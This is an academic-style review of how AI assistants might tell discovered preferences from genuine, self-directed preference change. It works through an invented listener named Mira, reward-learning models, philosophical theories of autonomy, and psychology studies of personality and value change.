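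They say an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by that function. To apply this to Mira, we must first decide whether to score her jazz listening by her old rewards or her new ones, which is the point in dispute. They also acknowledge that their model cannot represent self-determination, so it makes no difference in the model that Mira herself turned the switch on.

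### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some researchers make progress by assuming that the person is learning about a fixed reward function. In work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a learner tries actions and finds out how rewarding they are, while a predictor sees only the actions and tries to infer the rewards. The film viewer who settles on thrillers is the learner, and the recommender is the predictor. What the recommender can infer about the rewards depends on how the viewer learns.

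In one model the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. Regret is the total reward the viewer would have had by always choosing the best option, minus the total they actually got. For such a viewer, the predictor can do well by guessing that the most recent choice is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the situation never varies, the total regret from following these guesses exceeds the limit on the viewer's own regret by at most 1.

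The predictor cannot recover how much the viewer likes the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this by considering a viewer who picks thrillers every time. This viewer has no regret whether thrillers are the only films worth watching or every genre is equally good. The choices are the same in both cases, so no method can get both right, and in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

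In the other model, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. The viewer now sometimes chooses weaker options, and chooses them more often the more it likes them. The predictor can therefore estimate the rewards from how often the viewer has picked each option so far. If β is known and the viewer's estimates improve fast enough, the predictor's average error for the whole reward function shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a predictor could also closely match the viewer's eventual choice probabilities.

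With two options, this counting method is the same as pooling Mira's choices. The guarantee explains why pooling is reasonable for someone making a discovery, since early mistakes count for less as the record grows. Mira fits the Boltzmann model better than the no-regret model because she still picks pop a fifth of the time, so her average regret would never approach zero unless she valued the genres equally.

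Both models keep the true reward function fixed, so a predictor based on either could treat Mira's change only as a discovery. If she deliberately took up a new genre every year, the predictor would have no fixed reward function to converge on, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that also acts on the person's behalf. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person names an arm and a robot decides which arm to pull. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only which arm the person named.

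If the person already knows the arms and asks for the best one most often, the robot can pull whichever arm they have requested most. This rule can fail when the person is still learning. A person who always asks for the arm that has given the best rewards so far may settle too early on a poor one, and the robot then helps keep them on it.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. For four of the five human learning strategies they tried, a robot that assumed the person was a noisy expert left the person worse off than having no robot. When the person usually asked for the arm that had done best so far, a robot with the correct model of their learning raised total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed expertise lowered it by 3.95. In a variant where the robot chose between pulling an arm itself and letting the person choose, the successful robots tended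 to explore the arms for the person, then watch what the person chose, then stick with the arm that seemed best.

That pattern would suit Mira if she had a hidden love of jazz, because the robot would have played her some early on. It would suit her much less if she came to like jazz only after practice. She would still ask for pop after a few early samples, and the robot would settle on pop. By the time she began her project, it might be replacing the jazz she asked for with the pop it had learned she liked. An assistant that acts can do more than a predictor that only watches, both to help someone learn and to obstruct a change that its model leaves out.

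### Separating temptation from enrichment

Other models address lapses. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

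Kleinberg and colleagues model each user of a media platform as having an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay on the platform. A long session might mean that the thoughtful self was enjoying the content or that it rarely got to decide, and the length alone doesn't show which. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a moral judgement as well as a modelling choice.

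Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a way to separate the two influences using ratings. Each item has an enrichment value, u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, v, which is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings combine the two in different proportions:

choice score = λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

rating score = λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

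The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. If we know both weights, we can solve the equations for u and v.

Suppose that halfway through her project, Mira still mostly plays pop. Jazz is 1.4 points behind pop in her choices but 1 point ahead in her ratings. If enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, jazz is 2.2 points ahead on enrichment and 2.6 behind on temptation, so the assistant should help her play more jazz. But if we swap the weights, assuming that people rate to impress and choose what they really like, pop is 2.6 points ahead on enrichment and jazz is only more tempting. The data are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends entirely on the normative assumption about ratings.

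Anwar and colleagues' recommender produced more enrichment than its competitors in simulations, including some based on film ratings from the MovieLens website. Those ratings came from real people, but the researchers had to simulate which films users were offered and chose, and they measured enrichment using their own model. The results therefore show that the recommender works well if the model is right, but not whether ratings reveal what people want.

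Because u and v stay fixed for each user, the model cannot represent a real change of preference. It could explain Mira's later jazz listening as a case where she preferred jazz all along and gradually learned to resist pop. Her first ten weeks would then count as one long lapse. If she really did prefer pop at the time, that explanation is wrong, because she was choosing what she wanted.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers a user who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting and keep them listening for longer. An algorithm that maximises listening time will play the singer. The user can steer it by refusing those songs often enough, but each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if the user looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that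 the user needs much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that gains them nothing.

A signal like this could help Mira during her project by letting her reject pop even on evenings when she would have listened to it. Shirali assumes that a person's interests are fixed within a session but may differ between sessions. The model can therefore represent Mira before and after her change, but it treats her as two types of user and doesn't describe how she got from one to the other.

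### Discounting old choices

A more direct way to handle change is to give old data less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models trained on human comparisons. Their method multiplies the loss for each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the faster old comparisons lose their influence.

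If we count time in weeks and set γ to 0.9, Mira's assistant puts jazz ahead after five weeks of the new pattern, compared with just over ten under simple pooling. The weighted share of jazz reaches 64% after ten weeks and 75% after twenty. Under simple pooling, jazz's share would take 110 weeks to reach 75%.

Son and colleagues assume a limit on how much the reward function can change, but they make no assumption about why it changes. The assistant can therefore adopt Mira's new taste without her having to justify it, but this can also lead the assistant to misread her choices in other situations. Suppose she has loved jazz for years, then goes through a difficult period and plays pop 80% of the time, while still wishing she were listening to jazz. After seven weeks the assistant would rate pop above jazz. It would do the same if the music service had pushed her towards pop to save on licence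 fees.

Discounting everything by age also throws away information that is still correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of someone who starts to want longer answers from a chatbot but still wants them to be accurate. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, the paper's system lowers its confidence in its estimates for the features involved and leaves the rest unchanged. With this method, Mira's assistant could reconsider her taste in genres without forgetting that she dislikes live recordings.

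They tested the system on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot responses, and simulated preference change by reversing some users' ratings. When half of the users' ratings were reversed, the system earned an average reward of 0.641 out of 1. A learner that kept updating but never explored earned 0.601, and the best version that learned only from a fixed number of recent interactions earned 0.560. A learner that never updated did no better than random choice, at about 0.54. These results are a good reason to adapt to change, but the artificial reversals had no motive behind them, so the experiment can't show whether a system should treat a chosen change differently from an imposed one.

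Chatbots that read a user's whole history can make the opposite mistake and rely on old preferences for too long. Li and colleagues gave 25 language models multiple-choice questions about what their simulated users currently wanted. When a preference had changed, the user had mentioned the life event behind the change without stating the new preference. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

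The added sentence in that benchmark is always true, but real people's descriptions of themselves are less dependable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared what users said they cared about with how they rated responses, and found a link for five of eight qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. The relationship was weakly negative for the quality labelled "values", which they interpret as a sign that people were describing an ideal. Mira might likewise say halfway through her project that she loves jazz, because she hopes it will soon be true.

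## When a change of preference is a person's own

Even if the assistant knew that Mira's preference had really changed, under the respect view it would still need to know whether the change was her own doing. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. They devised most of their tests for autonomy to decide when we may interfere with someone's choices, but an assistant could apply the same tests to a change of preference.

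Five cases show how the tests differ. Mira practised listening to jazz until she loved it. A contented addict craves a drug and is glad to crave it. Someone who cannot afford university gradually stops wanting to go. In an example from Pettigrew, a recruit who dislikes conformity joins the police, knowing that officers nearly always become more conformist. Another person takes a pill that will make them love jazz by morning. Only Mira and the pill-taker set out to change what they want. The recruit foresees a change without aiming at it, and the addict and the would-be student may never have noticed their preferences changing.

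### Approval by higher-order preferences

The best-known test comes from Harry Frankfurt. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises it, a desire is a person's own if they want to have it, want it to lead them to act, and are satisfied with wanting this. They are satisfied if they have no higher-level aversion to wanting it. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the same decade as Frankfurt's.

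Frankfurt illustrated his theory with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants to be rid of the craving but takes the drug anyway. The wanton addict has no view about which desire they should act on. The willing addict wants the craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded, so this craving passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) draws the same conclusion for every theory that requires only that a motive fit the person's own point of view. On these theories, an addict who has no objection to the addiction is autonomous, even if they cannot resist the drug, and regardless of how they came to approve of it.

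Mira and the pill-taker both pass easily, since they wanted to love jazz and are glad that they do. The would-be student also passes if they have accepted not wanting to go and would prefer to stay that way. The recruit fails before joining because they do not want to become conformist, but may pass a few years later if they have come to approve of being conformist.

Frankfurt's 1971 essay also contains a stricter standard. In a passage quoted in Pomona College teaching notes, he writes that people exercise freedom of the will by making their will match their second-order volitions. Someone who realises that the match is "only a happy chance" feels the lack of that freedom. By this standard Mira does better than the contented addict, because she worked to bring her taste into line with her wish, while the addict's craving and approval may match only by chance.

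### The regress, and why higher orders should rule

If Mira's love of jazz is her own because she has a higher-order preference to love it, what makes that higher-order preference her own? She could have a third-order preference for it, but the same question would then apply to that one. Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Frankfurt's reply that the series can end with a "decisive commitment", and Watson's response that ending it there is arbitrary if the person has no reason to. Frankfurt then explained that a commitment is decisive when someone makes it without reservation and sees no need to deliberate further. They may still be mistaken, but so may anyone who deliberates. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction, by which he meant an absence of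 restlessness or resistance.

This reply stops the regress, because Mira can be at ease with her wish to love jazz without forming any further preference about it. But people can also be at ease because they have given up, or because someone has interfered with them. A hypnotist who implanted a love of jazz could also implant contentment with it. The person's approval would then rest on something they never had a chance to endorse.

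Stopping the regress does not answer Pettigrew's question of why the higher-order preference should take priority. Marilyn Friedman raised the same worry with the case of a housewife who has a higher-order desire to be obedient. If we suspect that her upbringing instilled this desire, her occasional urge to rebel looks at least as much her own as the desire to obey. Friedman proposed that people should integrate their desires without automatically giving any level priority. Under that proposal, Mira's enjoyment of pop would have counted when she decided whether to continue her project.

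Other philosophers keep a special role for reflection but explain its authority differently. For Laura Ekstrom, a preference has authority if it coheres with the rest of the person's character. For Michael Bratman, authority comes from long-term plans, because these organise a person's life over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another group of theories, in which higher-order attitudes get their authority from the reasoning behind them. On this view, Mira's wish would have authority because she could weigh it against her other beliefs and wants, and would give it up if she found good reason to.

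These replies help, but in each of them a preference needs more than being higher-order to have authority. An assistant that followed them could not rely on "I want to want this" alone, but would also need to know how the wish fits into the person's life or how they came to have it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes the two main kinds of hierarchical theory as different responses to the regress. Structural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, concern how a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural theories concern the process of reflection behind them.

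### How the preference came about

The argument for considering a preference's history relies on cases where two people have the same preferences now but acquired them in different ways. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann is extremely hard-working because she has chosen to be. Beth is more easygoing until their dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Both women now approve of their devotion to work, so both pass Frankfurt's test, and an assistant that knew only their current preferences could not tell them apart either. Yet it is hard to believe Beth's values are her own in the way Ann's are.

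John Christman's theory of autonomy, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, starts from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and adds the process by which a person acquires a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
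- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
- their reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth fails Christman's test because she would have objected had she known what the brainwashers were doing. Mira passes because she followed the process closely and kept going. The would-be student's result depends on how they would have reacted to noticing that they were losing interest in university only because they could not pay for it. Some people would be indignant and hold on to the ambition, while others would be relieved to let it go, so the test can give different results for two people with the same circumstances and present preferences. Exhaustion or money worries might also have left the student with little capacity to reflect, in which case their lack of resistance would not be evidence that they accepted the change.

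The contented addict may have watched the craving grow without objecting. But drugs can inhibit reflection, and if that is why the addict didn't object, they fail the test. Mele observes that the rationality condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, and reports that Christman also wants people to be minimally rational at present. This added requirement matters for an addict who made a considered decision to start but can no longer think clearly about stopping.

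Whether the recruit passes depends on how the change happens. They knew it was likely and joined anyway, and if they notice themselves deferring to colleagues and don't try to stop, they would pass. But by then they have already become somewhat more conformist, so they are less inclined to resist than they were when they applied for the job. When values change gradually, the standard a person uses to judge the process can change with them.

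The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two difficulties for Christman's account. A person might freely choose to give up their autonomy, in which case the history is faultless but the result is not self-government. A person might also endorse a desire but object to how others forced it on them. For example, someone whose parents made them practise the piano for years may now love the piano and still think the treatment was wrong. Christman's first condition counts against this love because the person would have resisted the treatment, which seems the wrong result if they have since thought carefully about the love and made it central to their life.

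Mele's later account is narrower. It applies to attitudes that a person acquired in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, and that they are now practically unable to shed. It makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, as the pill-taker did. The drug bypasses the pill-taker's judgement as thoroughly as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's, but only the pill-taker asked for it.

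History may still not be enough. *Beyond History* adds the condition that a person must remain willing and able to review an attitude in the light of new evidence, and to drop it if they rationally judge that they should. This deals well with the addict, who might have a blameless history and full approval but could not stop if they discovered that the drug was damaging their heart. Whether the pill-taker meets the condition depends on what happens after the pill has worked. They meet it if the new taste responds to experience as other tastes do, but not if the pill has fixed the taste permanently, even though they chose it.

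### Sour grapes and character planning

The would-be student has an adaptive preference, which is a preference shaped by what is available. The standard illustration, which Jon Elster used in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to suit their possibilities. Both relieve the tension between what someone wants and what they can have, but Elster thought that only the fox's response undermines autonomy.

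Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, finds three ways of drawing this line in Elster's work and thinks none of them succeeds. The first contrasts merely causal processes with deliberate ones, but this does not match the difference that matters. The second contrasts unconscious changes with conscious ones, which would condemn a huge number of ordinary preferences that nobody formed consciously. The third depends on whether drives or higher-order preferences shape the change, but a person can also adapt their higher-order preferences to narrow circumstances, as the obedient housewife does.

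Colburn proposes instead that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This requires endorsement, meaning that the person would judge the thing valuable on reflection, and independence, meaning that no influence prevents them from deciding for themselves. Covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert when it explains a preference only while the person is unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. If they find out, they may disown the desire or find another reason to keep it, but either way the adverts alone no longer explain it. The same applies to the fox, who could not keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

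This test separates two versions of the would-be student. The first insists that university is a waste of time and doesn't know that the cost explains this opinion. That preference fails the test because it has a covert explanation. The second knows that the cost is the obstacle, decides not to spend years regretting it, and deliberately cultivates an interest in work they can get. Colburn treats a very similar case, in which someone who is always hungry consciously develops a taste for cheap food, as uncontroversial character planning. The taste is that person's own, even though something may be badly wrong with their situation.

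Mira passes because she knows why she loves jazz. The pill-taker probably passes too. Colburn notes that someone who fails to change their own character might openly decide to hire an expert in covert methods, and this would still count as character planning. The recruit passes if they could accept "I value conformity because I work among people who do" as the explanation for their outlook and still hold it. Whether the addict passes depends on whether they understand how the drug contributes to their enthusiasm for it.

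*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015) extends the idea to wellbeing, arguing that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go well exactly when the preference has no covert explanation. If that is right, an assistant trying to benefit the student should not simply act on the belief that university is a waste of time. *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. The reply has some force when a person has unknowingly stopped wanting something they could never have. They may be happier for it, and it isn't obvious whom an assistant would help by treating their contentment as suspect.

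### Adaptation under injustice

The philosopher David Enoch instead holds that a person's choices are not fully autonomous if they rest on adaptive preferences that oppression or injustice produced, even when the person endorses those preferences. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, explains why some such restriction is necessary. Everyone faces limited options and most people come to value what they can have, so if every adaptive preference lacked autonomy, almost nobody's choices would be protected from interference. One example is a teenager who would love to be a great composer, learns that they have more talent for philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy. Nobody has wronged this teenager, so Enoch's criterion does not count against the new preference.

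Pettigrew offers a counterexample in which injustice produces the change. A self-reliant gay man in a severely homophobic society joins an activist group because he cannot defeat the oppression alone. He dislikes collective action at first but grows to value it, and eventually he would choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression shaped this preference by removing the alternative, yet we would hesitate to call his choice to work with others non-autonomous.

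Enoch's criterion also risks circularity. Imagine a society that steers women towards mildly altruistic preferences and men towards mildly self-centred ones, then gives each group roles that satisfy them. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are suspect adaptations, but by Enoch's criterion, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about either question. The criterion is easier to apply to the would-be student if we can establish on other grounds, such as a right to education, that the fees are unjust.

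An assistant would first have to check that the preference was adaptive. Pettigrew distinguishes a man who comes to prefer relationships with women because his religious community abhors his sexuality from one who still prefers men but would rather not lose the community. The second man's underlying preference is intact, and he has weighed it against losing the community. Likewise, a student who doesn't apply to university may want to go as much as ever but be unable to pay. The record of choices would be the same if the student had stopped wanting to go. The assistant could tell the difference if someone offered the student a full scholarship, or if it asked what the student would do with one.

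### Working towards a value not yet in view

The tests so far concern whether someone approves of a preference or how they acquired it. Agnes Callard asks how a person can rationally pursue a preference they do not yet have. If Mira already saw what was good about jazz, she would hardly need the project, and if she saw nothing in it, she would seem to have no reason to begin. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard describes people in this position as acting on proleptic reasons. They pursue something before they can fully appreciate its value, knowing that their appreciation is defective and that they need to improve it. Callard calls this aspiration.

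Aspirants often need outside inducements to keep going. Mira might promise herself a dessert for finishing an album. She is still an aspirant because she would turn down inducements that did not help her value the music for itself. If she only wanted to impress a friend who loves jazz, and would happily have faked a love of it, she would not be aspiring to love jazz, even if she ended up loving it.

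Callard also denies that a single decision brings about such a change. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, gives the example of people who are thinking of becoming parents. They imagine it, spend time with children and try to learn what it would be like, so the moment of saying "let's go for it" is part of a longer process that can stop and start. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* explains that Callard rejects the view that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change happens by itself. The pill fits that view, because the person who takes it may begin with the same inkling about jazz as Mira but has nothing left to do after swallowing it.

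The recruit may well be aspiring to become a good police officer, but they are not aspiring to conformity, because they see no value in it that they hope to understand better. The contented addict is not aspiring either, unless they took up the drug in search of some good they had glimpsed. The student who cultivates new interests might be aspiring if they suspect the work has real worth. Otherwise, they are just making the best of things. If any of these changes is not aspiration, that does not count seriously against it, because Callard describes one way of becoming someone new and there may be others that are equally a person's own.

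*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants seem to have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Many people who take up jazz enjoy a few recordings from the start and want more, so this would be an odd description of them. Mira's project is easier to understand if she is like them, but the more she enjoyed jazz at first, the closer her case comes to discovery.

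### Self-determination and the ability to turn back

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determined it themselves, and the more they remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann uses "legitimate" in roughly the sense that applies to political institutions, so legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are better. Judging the values themselves is awkward because the change also alters the standard the person would judge them by.

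In each of Ammann's examples, a person comes to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and listens attentively for several weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive substances on its members. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender fills their feed with videos about it. Daniel's change looks legitimate and Elsa's does not, although she may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings with the cult. Finley's case falls in between, because they could have stopped watching, but they had no prior inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, and the recommender may have been serving its owner's commercial interests.

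Under the criterion, the contented addict's case is much like Elsa's, because someone may choose the first doses freely and then lose the ability to stop. The student who cannot pay has little power to redirect the change, even if nobody is manipulating them. The recruit can resign, though this gets harder as the job becomes their livelihood and their colleagues become their friends. The pill-taker meets only one of the criterion's two parts, because they determined the change completely but could do nothing about it once they had swallowed the pill. A weak pill that they had to take every night for a month would come closer to meeting both, since they could stop partway through.

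One objection is that some worthwhile changes only work if people cannot back out, just as stopping halfway across a hanging bridge can be dangerous. Ammann accepts that the criterion would reject some changes that people would later have been glad of, and considers this acceptable in exchange for protection against much worse ones. Ammann also presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against cases such as parenting and education. Parents shape their children's values all the time, and small children cannot direct the process.

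### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Approved by higher-order preferences | Formed in a way they would not resist | Free of covert influence | Aspiration | Self-determined and open to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contented addict | Yes | Doubtful, if the drug impairs reflection | Only if they understand the drug's part in it | Unlikely | No |
| Would-be student | Yes, if at peace with it | Varies from person to person | Only if they adapted knowingly | Usually not | Mostly not |
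| Police recruit | Not before joining, perhaps after | Yes, if they noticed and went along | Probably | No | Partly |
| Pill-taker | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Chosen freely, but not open to correction |

Mira's change of taste passes all the tests, so an assistant that knew how she came to love jazz would have good reason to treat the change as hers. But if her friends had mocked her taste until she was ashamed of it, or the music service had hidden its promotion of jazz, the change could fail the tests that concern history and covert influence, even though her listening record would be exactly the same.

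The conflict is sharpest in the addict's case. An assistant that relied on approval alone would have to treat the craving just as it treats Mira's love of jazz. Whether the person can review and drop the preference seems to distinguish the two cases better. If Mira found that jazz gave her headaches, she could stop listening and would probably lose interest in time, whereas the addict's craving would continue no matter what they learned about the drug.

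Mira and the pill-taker start with the same wish and end with the same taste. Over the weeks in between, Mira had repeated chances to find that she disliked the music, or the person she was becoming, and stop. Her persistence is evidence that she really wanted the change, and taking the pill provides no such evidence. This difference justifies more caution before someone takes the pill. It is a much weaker reason to deny afterwards that the taste is theirs, given that they knew what they were choosing and are pleased with it.

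When a change fails the tests, the old preference does not automatically take precedence. It may do no better on the same tests. Mira, for example, never decided to like pop. The tests may show that we should give less weight to the student's indifference to university, but not that the student secretly still wants to go.

### When approval counts, and whose it is

Because approval can change along with preferences, a test based on approval must specify when the person has to approve. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self. If people must endorse a preference at the time they have it, the contented addict counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If they must endorse it at some other time, such as before the change, many parents fail the test, because before they had children they did not endorse the priorities they later had. The recruit is in the same position.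 If approval is required both before and after the change, Mira and the pill-taker pass, but some of the most important changes in ordinary lives do not count as the person's own. Approval afterwards is also not always reassuring, since people can be glad of changes that others covertly pushed on them.

One reply draws on theories that tie autonomy to long-term plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on these theories, people persist through time and plans help make a person more than a sequence of mental states. Someone who decides to adopt a child may not yet endorse a parent's priorities, but they endorse a plan they expect to lead there. Similarly, the recruit's growing conformity is part of a plan to become a police officer, though they accepted it only as a downside. This reply handles parenthood better than a rule that considers approval at only one moment. But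 the difficulty remains, because people also change their plans, and an addict can organise their whole life around a drug.

Callard's account suggests another reply for some cases. Before her project, Mira already regarded her judgement of jazz as defective and hoped to acquire a better one. Her earlier self therefore had reason to defer to her later self, and the two do not really compete. This reply does not apply to the recruit, who never thought of their dislike of conformity as a defect.

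Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the successive selves that make up the person. Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which someone has at a particular time, from global autonomy, which belongs to a whole life. We could say that selves have local autonomy and persons have global autonomy. But a self in this sense may last for years, from one change of preferences to the next, and we would still have to say which kind of autonomy matters more when the two conflict, for example when someone binds their future self to a decision that self would reject.

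If autonomy belongs to the whole person, Mira clearly exercised it in her project, because she shaped the course of her own life and approves of the result. If it belongs to each self, the Mira who preferred pop and the Mira who prefers jazz are each autonomous in their own listening. The project is then something that one self did to another, and the later self's authority over what to play tonight comes from her own approval of jazz, not from the earlier self's plan. Both views favour jazz now that the project is over, but they can diverge while it is under way, when the current self's wish for pop this evening conflicts with the whole person's plan.

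## How people change their own preferences, and how this is modelled

Mira is an invented case, so her success does not show that real people can deliberately change what they want. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that an average of 60% of young adults across many countries want to change their personality, and that having such a goal predicts later change. Psychologists have also run trials to see whether coaching helps. They have mostly measured personality traits and broad values, so we have to consider how relevant each result is to preferences.

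### Trials of deliberate personality change

In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone coach called PEACH on 1,523 people. Each participant chose a trait to strengthen or weaken, and for three months a chatbot gave them exercises, feedback and encouragement. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* reports that the most popular goals were to feel fewer negative emotions (27%), be more conscientious (26%) and be more extraverted (25%). The coaching resembled Mira's project. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, PEACH made people aware of the gap between how they were and how they wanted to be, then got them to practise new behaviour.

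Participants changed in the direction they had chosen. Those who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also reported an increase, of 0.35, but the decrease they reported, 0.22, was not statistically significant. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

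A randomly chosen control group waited a month before starting, and changed less in that time than people who already had the coach. The randomised comparison therefore covers only the first month, and the evidence for later months comes from comparing participants with their earlier selves. The gap between participants and observers may exist because friends don't see someone's private worries fade, or because participants described the person they hoped to become.

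Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, followed 165 people aged 19 to 78 through an eight-week course on handling stress and dealing with others. Participants filled in questionnaires and also took an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times rather than self-description to measure how readily someone connects a trait with themselves. On the questionnaires' five-point scale, emotional stability rose by about 0.6 over the course and extraversion by about 0.2. The reaction-time test showed an increase in extraversion during the first half of the course but no change in emotional stability.

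A year later, the gain in emotional stability measured by questionnaire had lasted, while extraversion had fallen back slightly. Only 98 people were still answering the questionnaires, and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The younger participants had started with a stronger wish to become extraverted, but the researchers found no sign that they changed more than the older ones, who did more of the exercises. An assistant should therefore be careful about predicting that someone will change because they strongly want to.

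A trait is a pattern of feeling and behaviour, whereas a reward function ranks outcomes. Suppose someone becomes more outgoing and now goes to a party every week. They may have come to prefer parties to evenings at home, they may have preferred parties all along and only now have the confidence to go, or they may still prefer staying in and be pushing themselves. Any of these would raise their extraversion score. The trials make it believable that weeks of practice can change a person in a direction they chose, but they do not show how often the person's preferences change too.

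### Values after a chosen change of life

Values are closer to preferences. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues asked people to rate how important values such as authority and independence were as guiding principles in their lives. They then subtracted each person's average rating from that person's rating of each value, so each score showed how much the person prioritised that value over others.

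Researchers surveyed 39 police trainees in England in the second week of training and again nine months later. At the start, the trainees already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than other British people their age. None of these values shifted significantly over the nine months. Pettigrew's recruit, who dislikes conformity and expects the job to change that, would have been unusual among them. With so few trainees, though, the study could have missed a small change.

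The results were similar for 131 psychology students and 65 business students, who answered surveys at the start of each of their three years at university. The psychology students began with more concern for other people's welfare and less interest in power, and the gap between the groups did not grow significantly. Some students were exceptions. For example, psychology students who were considering a lucrative career by their third year had come to care less about the welfare of people close to them. It isn't clear whether the career plans changed their values or the other way round.

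Polish migrants to Britain changed more. The researchers followed 151 of them for a year and a half from shortly after they arrived. The importance they gave to independence rose from 0.41 to 0.66, overtaking the British average of 0.48. Their scores for power rose from −1.39 to −1.08, closer to the British average of −0.93. Across all ten values in the questionnaire, the difference between the migrants and British people shrank by about half. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who values independence can still pursue it through hobbies, but a migrant has a new job, home, language and set of friends.

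As far as we know, these people did not choose a new life in order to acquire new values, so the findings are about change that follows from a decision, which is broader than self-directed preference change. They suggest that an assistant should treat a user's application to join the police as better evidence of values the user already had than of values they are about to adopt. A move abroad is a stronger reason to check whether old estimates of the user's values still hold. The assistant should also expect related values to change together. *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four longitudinal studies that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall.

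### Whether choosing something makes us like it more

Choosing may itself change preferences. In a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them again. They rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. The usual explanation is that people dislike having given something up and feel better once they think less of it.

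In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes a toaster, and choosing the toaster is further evidence that they like it. If an experimenter sorts the second ratings by what people chose, the chosen items will tend to score higher because people liked them more from the start. The experimenter then mistakes better information about a fixed preference for a change in it. Later experiments that correct for this have tended to find some real change. Mira's assistant has the same difficulty telling the discovery of a preference from a real change in one.

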